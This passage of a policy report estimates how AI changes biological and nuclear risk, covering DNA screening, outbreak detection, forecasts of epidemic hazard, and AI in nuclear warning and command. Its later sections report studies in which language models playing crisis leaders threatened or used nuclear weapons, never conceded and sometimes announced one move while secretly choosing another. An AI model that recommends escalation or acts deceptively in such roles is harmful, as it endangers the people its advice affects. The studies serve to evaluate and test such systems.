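Congress could extend the rules to everyone, and two bipartisan screening bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, were pending in November 2026. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Forecasters expect mandatory screening and model safeguards together to remove most of the extra epidemic risk they attribute to AI.

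The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would also impose screening and reporting duties, including for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The Act was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). International agreement may not be essential, though. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if only suppliers that screen could sell in America, foreign companies would adopt screening to keep their American customers.

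Partial coverage protects less than it seems to, because attackers can seek out suppliers that don't screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen their orders, and 90% of those would catch a dangerous one. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from them and never be caught. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore want policies that keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax. Their targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

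### Detecting an outbreak early

Detection systems take in hospital records, air and wastewater samples, and genetic sequences from patients. AI can look for unusual patterns across these sources, such as a cluster of odd pneumonia cases in a city whose sewage contains an unfamiliar virus. The system then alerts officials, who must investigate before the alert can have any effect.

Even a modestly faster response could be valuable. If cases double every five days, a response that starts 20 days sooner faces one-sixteenth as many cases. COVID-19 had reached nearly every country by March 2020. According to the Belfer Center's report, health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread, and AI combined with better sampling could shorten the delay.

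False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting a biological attack. BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for signs of one, has often mistaken natural microbes for weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that these errors damaged trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly.

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. A network of 1,000 sensors that each report once a day and are wrong one time in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm a day, or about 3,650 in a decade that might contain one real attack. AI that cut the error rate by 90% would still leave about 365. Officials would need a quick second test to tell real alarms from false ones, and AI might help more by choosing which alarms to check first than by generating additional ones.

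Public evidence does not yet show how many days AI would save in a real attack. The Pentagon has a project to add AI to its monitoring for biological threats, but better software cannot make up for missing samples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some kinds of threat.

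### Vaccines and treatments

AI can use a pathogen's genome to propose vaccine components or drugs to test. But design was already the quickest part of making a vaccine in 2020. The table shows how long Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took, from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in the United States.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|---|
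| Design | 11–13 January | 2 | Almost nothing |
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 | Some time, with more automated production |
| Early trials and preparation for the large one | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Some planning and analysis, but not the wait for immune responses |
| Large trial and regulatory review | 27 July–18 December | 144 | Some paperwork, but not the wait for infections and side effects |

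The whole process took 342 days. Governments and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, have since set a target of 100 days. Reaching it would mean cutting 242 days, and faster design could cut at most two of them.

The two-day figure understates the work needed to design a vaccine, because Moderna relied on years of research into related coronaviruses. AI could save far more time on an unfamiliar pathogen, where scientists wouldn't know which part to target. It could also help them prepare and test vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak, so that some of the slow steps would already be done when one began.

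Manufacturing may become faster too. The Belfer Center's report describes CEPI's interest in using AI to run small automated factories near an outbreak. Distribution depends more on money and politics. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Vaccination also depends on persuading people to accept it.

Drug development has similar limits. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012, according to the same report. Better predictions could help reverse that trend by ruling out bad candidates early. But a promising molecule still has to pass animal tests and clinical trials, and most of the time saved so far is in the work before them.

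### Why defences arrive late

An attacker can try a new AI capability on the day it appears, while defenders have to build a response, fund it and persuade many organisations to adopt it. The software fix for DNA screening was relatively simple, since a few companies could write it and send it to suppliers worldwide. It still took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. American screening policy will have taken three and a half years to get from the 2024 framework to full enforcement of its replacement.

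The evidence that defenders use is also often out of date. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in June 2025, one participant said that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested models made in 2022.

The longer new defences take to arrive, the longer a temporary rise in the hazard outweighs the later improvement. Suppose the biological hazard is 0.2% a year without stronger AI, and deployment doubles it for four years, until new defences permanently reduce it to 0.1%. Those four years add 0.8 percentage points to the cumulative hazard. Offsetting this increase takes another eight years at the lower rate, so deployment raises the risk over any period shorter than 12 years. If the defences took only two years to arrive, the cumulative hazard would break even after six years.

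Attackers face laboratory delays of their own, which give defenders some time to respond. Developers can also give defenders a head start by sharing a new model with them before releasing it to the public. The team behind the screening test kept the weakness secret until suppliers had the fix, so defenders could act before the disclosure alerted attackers, the reverse of the usual order. Such a head start is possible only when defenders find the problem first, and it is much harder to arrange when the dangerous capability comes from an open-weight model.

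### Does defence win in the long run?

Optimists can point out that defenders have far more people, money and computing power than any terrorist group. One improvement to screening software can protect every supplier that installs it. Some defences, such as good masks, cleaner indoor air and sequencing everything found in wastewater, also work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. For example, a good filter will trap an airborne virus even if an attacker has designed it to evade screening software.

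Pessimists reply that an attacker needs to find only one gap, such as a supplier that does not screen, while defenders have to close them all. Companies can update software on millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a new virus may require making and injecting billions of vaccine doses. Governments also tend to lose interest between epidemics. Even the new screening policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

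The evidence favours the pessimists for the next few years, because the capabilities that help attackers are spreading faster than governments are adopting defences. The longer-term outcome is less certain. Defence has a good chance where a single fix reaches everyone or a measure works against any pathogen, if someone pays for it in advance.

Many of the most durable defences depend little on AI, however. Governments could buy masks and air filters without deploying stronger models, so their full benefit should not be attributed to AI. Masks and filters would still reduce the harm that AI can do, because if AI doubled the biological hazard, it would add less risk when that hazard was already small.

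## From measured assistance to a yearly probability of an epidemic

Trials of AI assistance measure how often people succeed at a task, but the test for total risk needs the yearly probability of an epidemic. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to multiply three factors:

hazard ≈ (attempts per year) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (chance that a success becomes an epidemic)

An attempt succeeds if someone makes and releases a working pathogen. With one attempt every ten years, a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance that the pathogen then spreads widely, the hazard is 0.2% a year.

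AI can change every factor. More people may attempt an attack if they believe a chatbot will help them with the hard parts. Help with planning and laboratory work raises the chance of success. The last factor rises if AI leads attackers to more dangerous pathogens, and falls if it brings earlier warnings or faster vaccines. Because the factors multiply, a 50% rise in each would make the hazard 3.4 times as high.

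The calculation also differs by type of attacker. Suppose novices account for a quarter of the hazard, and AI makes them five times as likely to succeed but helps nobody else. The total hazard then only doubles, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. Including laboratory accidents makes the proportional increase smaller still, because AI help for attackers doesn't make accidents more common.

### Experts' forecasts for 2028

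In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked for the overall probability directly instead of estimating the separate factors. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters on how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

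The experts' median forecast was 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 things AI might achieve by early 2026 and asked for a new forecast for each, assuming it had happened. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%, a hazard multiplier of five. Some of the other achievements raised it by a similar amount, and the general forecasters gave similar answers.

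Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted two sets of safeguards. The safeguards would therefore remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk. Developers would keep the most capable models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their refusals, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. Neither set of safeguards is fully in place as of 2026, so the 0.4% forecast does not apply to current conditions.

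The experts' median estimate was lower for a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza (1.25%) than for one in which AI does well on a written test (1.5%), even though the first seems far more dangerous. The difference is probably noise, which is a reason not to read much into the exact figures.

### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated each factor separately. Its model covers only attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, a lower threshold than in the survey.

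In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists would rate as satisfactory. With no new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

The table gives Righetti's central assumptions. Where a figure changes in the AI scenario, the new figure follows an arrow. The last row is the product of the other rows and a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.

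| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles and avoid detection | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
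| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

(Righetti's own tables label the third row as the share caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who get through. The last row sums to slightly more than the published totals, which come from simulations.)

Biologists with a PhD account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, but with AI, most of the risk comes from the much larger group of graduates without a PhD.

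Righetti assumes that AI makes people without a PhD more capable and that twice as many of them try, because better odds would attract them (the last arrows in the fourth row). If the same number tried as before, the total in the last row would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motives, which no laboratory trial could test.

The model's weakest evidence is on motives. Righetti compared past cases of biological terrorism, which suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million people, with plots to assassinate American presidents, which suggest ten times as many. Some survey answers were far higher. Public records also miss plots that police stop quietly or that people abandon. The United States has about one reported case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year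 intend to use it.

How long attackers persist also matters. Drawing on past plots and the survey, Righetti assumes that the number still trying halves each time the duration doubles, so only about 8% of those who work for a month are still trying after a year. Yet on the survey's figures, 63% of the successes among science graduates without AI would come from people who kept trying for at least a year. AI could therefore raise the success rate a great deal by shortening the work, even if it only helped people do what they could eventually have done alone.

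Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000. This looks low given the model's assumptions. In the model, an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, so an extra 0.9 percentage points of risk would mean about 22,000 more deaths a year. The published figure seems to be the median of the simulations, which gives little weight to rare but very deadly outcomes.

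Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Among the six experts alone, the median rise was from 0.2% to 0.6%, only a threefold increase. All eleven had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The model is also not independent of the larger survey, because Righetti helped run that survey and used its answers to set some of the model's assumptions.

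### Could the measured uplift produce a fivefold rise?

The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory used models of the same generation as the one that matched the virologists, so its results can be compared with the forecast. In the trial, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely. If every attacker gained that much and nothing else changed, the hazard would rise by 42%. A fivefold rise would also require about 3.5 times as many attempts (5 / 1.42 ≈ 3.5).

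A smaller increase in attempts would be enough if the gain applied separately to several steps. If three independent steps were each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, overall success would be 2.9 times as likely, and a fivefold rise would need only 1.7 times as many attempts. But Hong and colleagues also estimated the gain for the whole core sequence of three tasks at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which is entirely below the compounded figure of 2.9. With a gain of 1.32, a fivefold rise would need 3.8 times as many attempts.

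Even this may make the forecast look more plausible than it is, because the trial tested novices. In Righetti's model, people without a PhD account for about a quarter of the risk before AI. If AI helped only them, and only by a factor of 1.42, they would have to make about twelve times as many attempts for the total hazard to be five times as high.

Other effects could make up the difference. AI might help with steps that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, or help trained biologists more than novices. If attempts doubled, as Righetti assumes for people without a PhD, and help with the untested steps nearly doubled the chance of success again, the fivefold rise would follow. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial provides no support for them.

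Forecasters expect the hazard to rise less than laboratory success does. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial before its results came out, and most of them again three months later. In the second survey, they considered how a repeat of the trial might turn out. Their median forecast of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if AI again made little difference, 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded compared with 5% of those without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

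That pattern is about what Righetti's baseline implies. If people without a PhD became five times as likely to succeed and nothing else changed, the model's total hazard would double. By the same reasoning, the 1.42-fold gain in the trial would raise it by only about 11%.

| Estimate | Yearly probability before | After | Hazard multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey: AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
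| 2025 survey: half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Righetti's model of lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Later survey: a new trial finds fivefold uplift | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |

Most of these multipliers are for AI that helps novices more than the mid-2025 models did in the trial, so they are better read as forecasts of what stronger systems could do than as estimates of harm already done. For the models in the trial, a multiplier between 1 and 2 seems more plausible.

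None of the rows applies directly to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The superforecasters' 0.8% chance of such an engineered pandemic by 2100 is about 0.01% a year, a thirtieth of the 0.3% here. Righetti's main scenario assumes 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than 800 million. In a second scenario, AI or other tools also help find a more dangerous virus. The yearly probability then rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. For the largest catastrophes, help finding a more dangerous virus probably matters more than coaching novices.

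### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

The 1.5% in the survey is a forecast for a world in which AI matched top virologists by early 2026. Most of the experts had expected this after 2030, so the question asked them to imagine AI progressing much faster than they thought it would. This gave them reason to expect stronger models of every kind by 2028, including ones that anyone could download. Part of the increase reflects those models, so the forecast does not show that matching virologists raises the risk by itself.

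An extreme example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance to fast AI progress, with an epidemic risk of 1.5%, and a 92% chance to slow progress, with a risk of 0.2%. Suppose also that AI matches the virologists only if progress is fast, and that this skill is useless to attackers. The forecaster's overall estimate is 0.3%, and it rises to 1.5% if the forecaster learns that AI has matched the virologists. These figures match the survey's medians, but removing the skill from every model would not prevent any epidemics.

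The multiplier can also be too low, because the 0.3% baseline already includes some chance of fast progress. In the example, the risk is 0.2% in the slow world and 7.5 times that in the fast one, so a multiplier of five understates the difference between them.

The forecast for safeguards has the same problem. Governments that require DNA screening may also be spending more on vaccines and disease monitoring, so some of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% could come from that spending. To estimate the effect of screening alone, a survey would have to ask forecasters to hold everything else fixed.

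The later survey gives a further reason to doubt the 1.5% estimate. Its respondents were asked after AI had matched the virologists, yet their first median was only 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. They were different people, and some may not have known about the test, but the result suggests that the 1.5% was more a reaction to an imagined surprise than a stable view of how that skill affects the risk.

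### How far to trust the forecasters

Forecasters expected AI to take longer to reach high test scores than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The median forecast for the Active Site trial was that 12% of people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. These errors suggest that forecasters expected practical usefulness to rise with test scores more closely than it has.

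The superforecasters came closest, predicting a success rate of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. However, the virologists' forecasts imply that AI raises the success rate by a third, which is very close to the factor of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated. The superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists overestimated novices' ability more than they overestimated AI's effect, so the trial can't be used to decide which group's multiplier is more reliable.

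After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The estimates behind those medians varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Some of Righetti's reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap. Forecasts of outbreak risk moved closer together after the trial, but participants had also seen one another's answers, and converging that way may not have made their forecasts more accurate.

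A median can also understate the risk that matters for a decision, which is the average probability. Someone who thinks the yearly probability of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3% should put the chance of one next year at 1.55%, the average of the two. Righetti's ranges extend much further above the median than below it. If they are roughly log-normal, as such estimates often are, the average probability is more than twice the published median, both with and without AI.

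Better procedures can reduce some of these errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts investigate and discuss each question, then give a best guess and a range, to limit overconfidence. But the experts lack a record to check their estimates against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where experts can consult decades of breach reports, and notes that hardly anyone has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times. Waiting for a record would take too long, because ruling out a yearly hazard of 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 200 years without an epidemic.

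Some researchers propose using language models to simulate experts, who are scarce. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were keen to test the idea but worried that nobody had validated it. A simulated panel would be cheap and consistent, but it would have no more information than human experts about attacks that have never happened.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

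A larger laboratory trial with current models would most improve the estimate of the chance of success. If the internet-only group again succeeded 6.6% of the time, researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is four times as many as Active Site had. Including people with some biology training would matter at least as much as the trial's size, since in Righetti's model most of the risk without AI comes from trained biologists.

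No trial can measure how many people would try to cause an epidemic. Intelligence agencies may know more than is public, and AI developers can see some suspicious use of their own models. DNA suppliers will have to report flagged orders. If the government published yearly totals of these reports, they would give an early sign of whether attempts were becoming more common, though better screening would also raise the totals.

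Researchers could easily improve surveys by asking separately about accidents and deliberate attacks, and about attempts, success and spread, to show which factor people disagree on. They could also describe two worlds that differ only in whether attackers can use a given model. Readers could then tell whether a fivefold multiplier came from a belief that AI makes attackers more capable, a belief that it creates more attackers, or surprise at how fast AI was advancing.

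## AI in nuclear warning, advice and command

Anyone who wants to start an epidemic must first obtain a pathogen, but nine states already have nuclear weapons, so AI can change the nuclear risk without helping anyone build a weapon. During a crisis, it could affect what leaders believe, what advice they hear and how long they have to decide. The systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

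### From sensor to order

In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile later in its flight. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals mean an attack. If they think so, they brief the president, whose advisers present possible responses. An order to strike goes out in code to the crews, who check that it is genuine before they launch. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so the president may have only minutes to decide.

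AI could prevent mistakes at each step or cause new ones.

| Step | How AI could reduce error | How AI could add error |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Distinguish missiles from sunlight, space rockets and faulty equipment | Misread a signal unlike its training data, or data an enemy has altered |
| Judging the warning | Combine more sources in less time | Give a confident verdict that officers cannot check |
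| Advising the leader | Set out more options and their likely consequences | Invent facts, or rank options for reasons nobody can see |
| Sending the order | Find a route through damaged networks | Give hackers another way in |

In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a serious false alarm when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Better image analysis might have prevented the alarm. But if the analysis software had also been wrong and had given a 99% probability of attack, Petrov would have found it harder to justify his doubts.

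Automation can also remove people like Petrov from the chain. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected AI to automate some of the stages between a sensor and a weapon, where data now passes through a series of people. Suppose five people handle a warning and each has an even chance of noticing that it is false. About 3% of false warnings would get past all five. If software replaced two of them, it would have to catch three quarters of the false warnings that reached it to keep the risk the same.

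AI could lengthen or shorten decision time. If analysts need eight of the 20 minutes available, and software cuts this to two, the leader has 18 minutes to think instead of 12. But commanders might use the saved time to act sooner, especially if they fear losing their own missiles in the attack. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, lists shorter response times as a concern, along with malfunctions, intrusion and false outputs.

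Governments reveal little about the AI they have installed. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, described AI as "now integral" to its mission because it helps to analyse large amounts of data. Those data could be anything from maintenance records to missile warnings. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, who campaigns for limits on these uses, quotes the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He warns that speed could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. The Pentagon also intends to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. The Arms Control Association points out that a cyberattack meant to disrupt conventional forces could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

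### Fewer false alarms, but more convincing ones

A warning system that raises fewer false alarms also makes each alarm easier to believe. Suppose a system gives a verdict every hour, and the chance of an attack in any hour is one in a million, or a little under 1% a year. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 100,000 hours without an attack. Over 100 million hours, it would detect about 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real, so an officer who hears an alarm should put the chance of an attack at about 9%.

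If AI cut the false alarms to one in a million hours, there would be 100 of them instead of 1,000, so 99 of the 199 alarms would be real, or about 50%. False alarms would occur about once every 114 years instead of once every 11, but officers would have far more reason to believe each one.

Whether the new system lowers the risk of a mistaken launch depends on how leaders respond to its false alarms. If they would launch after 1% of the old system's false alarms, the risk under that system is about 0.09% a year. The new system produces a tenth as many false alarms, so the risk falls unless leaders become at least ten times as likely to act on each one. If they would launch after 5% of the new system's false alarms, the risk is about 0.04% a year. If they would launch after 20%, it is about 0.18%, twice the risk under the old system.

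Leaders would be right to take the new alarms more seriously, but half of those alarms would still be false. The danger is greater if people trust the system too much. A president who has seen it work perfectly for years might treat a 50% chance of attack as a near certainty.

The credibility of an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The table compares a calm period with a crisis in which the chance of an attack has risen to one in 10,000 an hour.

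| | One false alarm per 100,000 hours | One false alarm per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 50% |
| Crisis: chance that an alarm is real | 91% | 99% |

In a crisis, leaders already have good reason to believe an alarm from the old system. Better warning software would therefore hardly change how much they believe an alarm, but it would remove nine tenths of the false ones. This is why it would help most clearly in a crisis, provided it still works. However, it would also face jamming, decoys and unusual troop movements that were rare in its training data. No government could confirm the lower error rate from experience, because showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in a million hours would take about 340 years without a false alarm.

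The usual protection against a false alarm is to wait for confirmation from a different kind of sensor. If two of the old sensors erred independently, both would give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Suppose AI means each sensor gives a tenth as many false alarms, but both now use the same software, and whatever fools one has a 10% chance of fooling the other. Both would then give a false alarm in the same hour once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as before. Officers who thought the sensors were independent would be almost certain that an attack was real. The example exaggerates the change, because real sensors have never been fully independent, but it shows why testing each sensor separately is not enough.

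False alarms are only one path to nuclear war. Leaders can also start a war on purpose, after receiving correct warnings but bad advice. If false alarms account for a quarter of the nuclear hazard, an AI system that halved the danger from them would multiply the total nuclear hazard by 0.875.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

Several researchers have tested what language models would do or recommend in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete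 surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

Nuclear threats or use occurred in almost every game. Payne's paper uses the figure that attracted most attention, 95%, both for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, and for the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes on military targets. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for signalling in its headline and the figure for use in a quotation from Payne.

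The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high because it seems to count every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats against cities. Payne reports that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even so, actual use was clearly common.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because random accidents in the simulation replaced its choices with more extreme ones. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

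GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the study cannot isolate their effect. In one deadline scenario, the players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. An outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a player could destroy the other side's cities and still win. A human player who cared only about winning might have learned to use nuclear weapons too.

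### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Half concerned crises in which a nuclear state had to decide how far to escalate, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses.

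In the escalation scenarios, models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Picking at random would have led to a nuclear option 40% of the time.

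The models' answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that a second attempt might produce the opposite advice. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but consistent advice is not always cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

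Models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most eight percentage points.

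### What the test designs add

A third study produced far more launches by making a nuclear strike an easy way to win. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a board game. Their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already certain to win without launching, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%.

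GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much the design matters.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one decision in a crisis | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne: games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: final move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

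(The figures from Payne include any games in which GPT-5.2 only threatened cities.)

Some of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. Games without a deadline lasted about 22 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of its turns would do so at least once in 36% of games that long, so the 17% is no more alarming than the benchmark result. Games with a deadline averaged 11 turns, and the same 2% would lead to nuclear use in about 20% of them. The deadlines, the scenarios or the scoring must account for the gap between that 20% and the observed 100%.

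The benchmark's design probably affects its results too. Models had to choose from a fixed list and could not ask for information or consult an ally. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. When they did, they mostly proposed combinations of the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

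### Why the simulations give no yearly hazard

These percentages describe what models do in simulated crises, usually with authority that no government proposes to give them. They are not probabilities of nuclear war. To estimate how AI changes the hazard of nuclear war, we would need to know how often such crises happen, how often leaders would receive AI advice, and how much that advice would change their decisions.

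Suppose a severe crisis occurs once every 20 years on average and leads to nuclear use 5% of the time. The hazard is then 0.25% a year. If leaders receive AI advice in half of these crises, and it raises the chance of nuclear use in them from 5% to 6%, the hazard becomes 0.275%, a multiplier of 1.1. If the advice instead lowers the chance to 4%, the multiplier is 0.9. We can't tell which multiplier is closer to the truth from the fact that a model chooses a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 23% of its answers to test questions, because human advisers might have given the same leaders worse advice.

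Few studies compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human group, but they cite a 2024 wargame by Lamparth and colleagues about a conflict between the United States and China, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That study compared models with people, but the hazard depends on how people decide after hearing from a model. A better experiment would measure AI's effect on human decisions by randomly giving some teams of experienced officials an AI adviser and comparing their decisions with those of teams without one, though it would still depend on an invented crisis.

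The simulations are more useful as tests of particular systems. A defence ministry that plans to use a model for crisis analysis could check whether the model's recommendations change when it is given a deadline, prompted in another language or asked the same question again. If they do, the ministry has good reason not to rely on the model, even though nobody can convert the result into a yearly probability.

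### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not, according to Jensen and colleagues. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a broader commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

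The difference matters because most of the errors described above occur before the decision. A president who launches after an AI system has misclassified a cloud as a missile still has full control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording seems to cover the warning software too, but it does not specify how much human involvement is enough. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a computer's assessment is involved but probably has little influence on the outcome.

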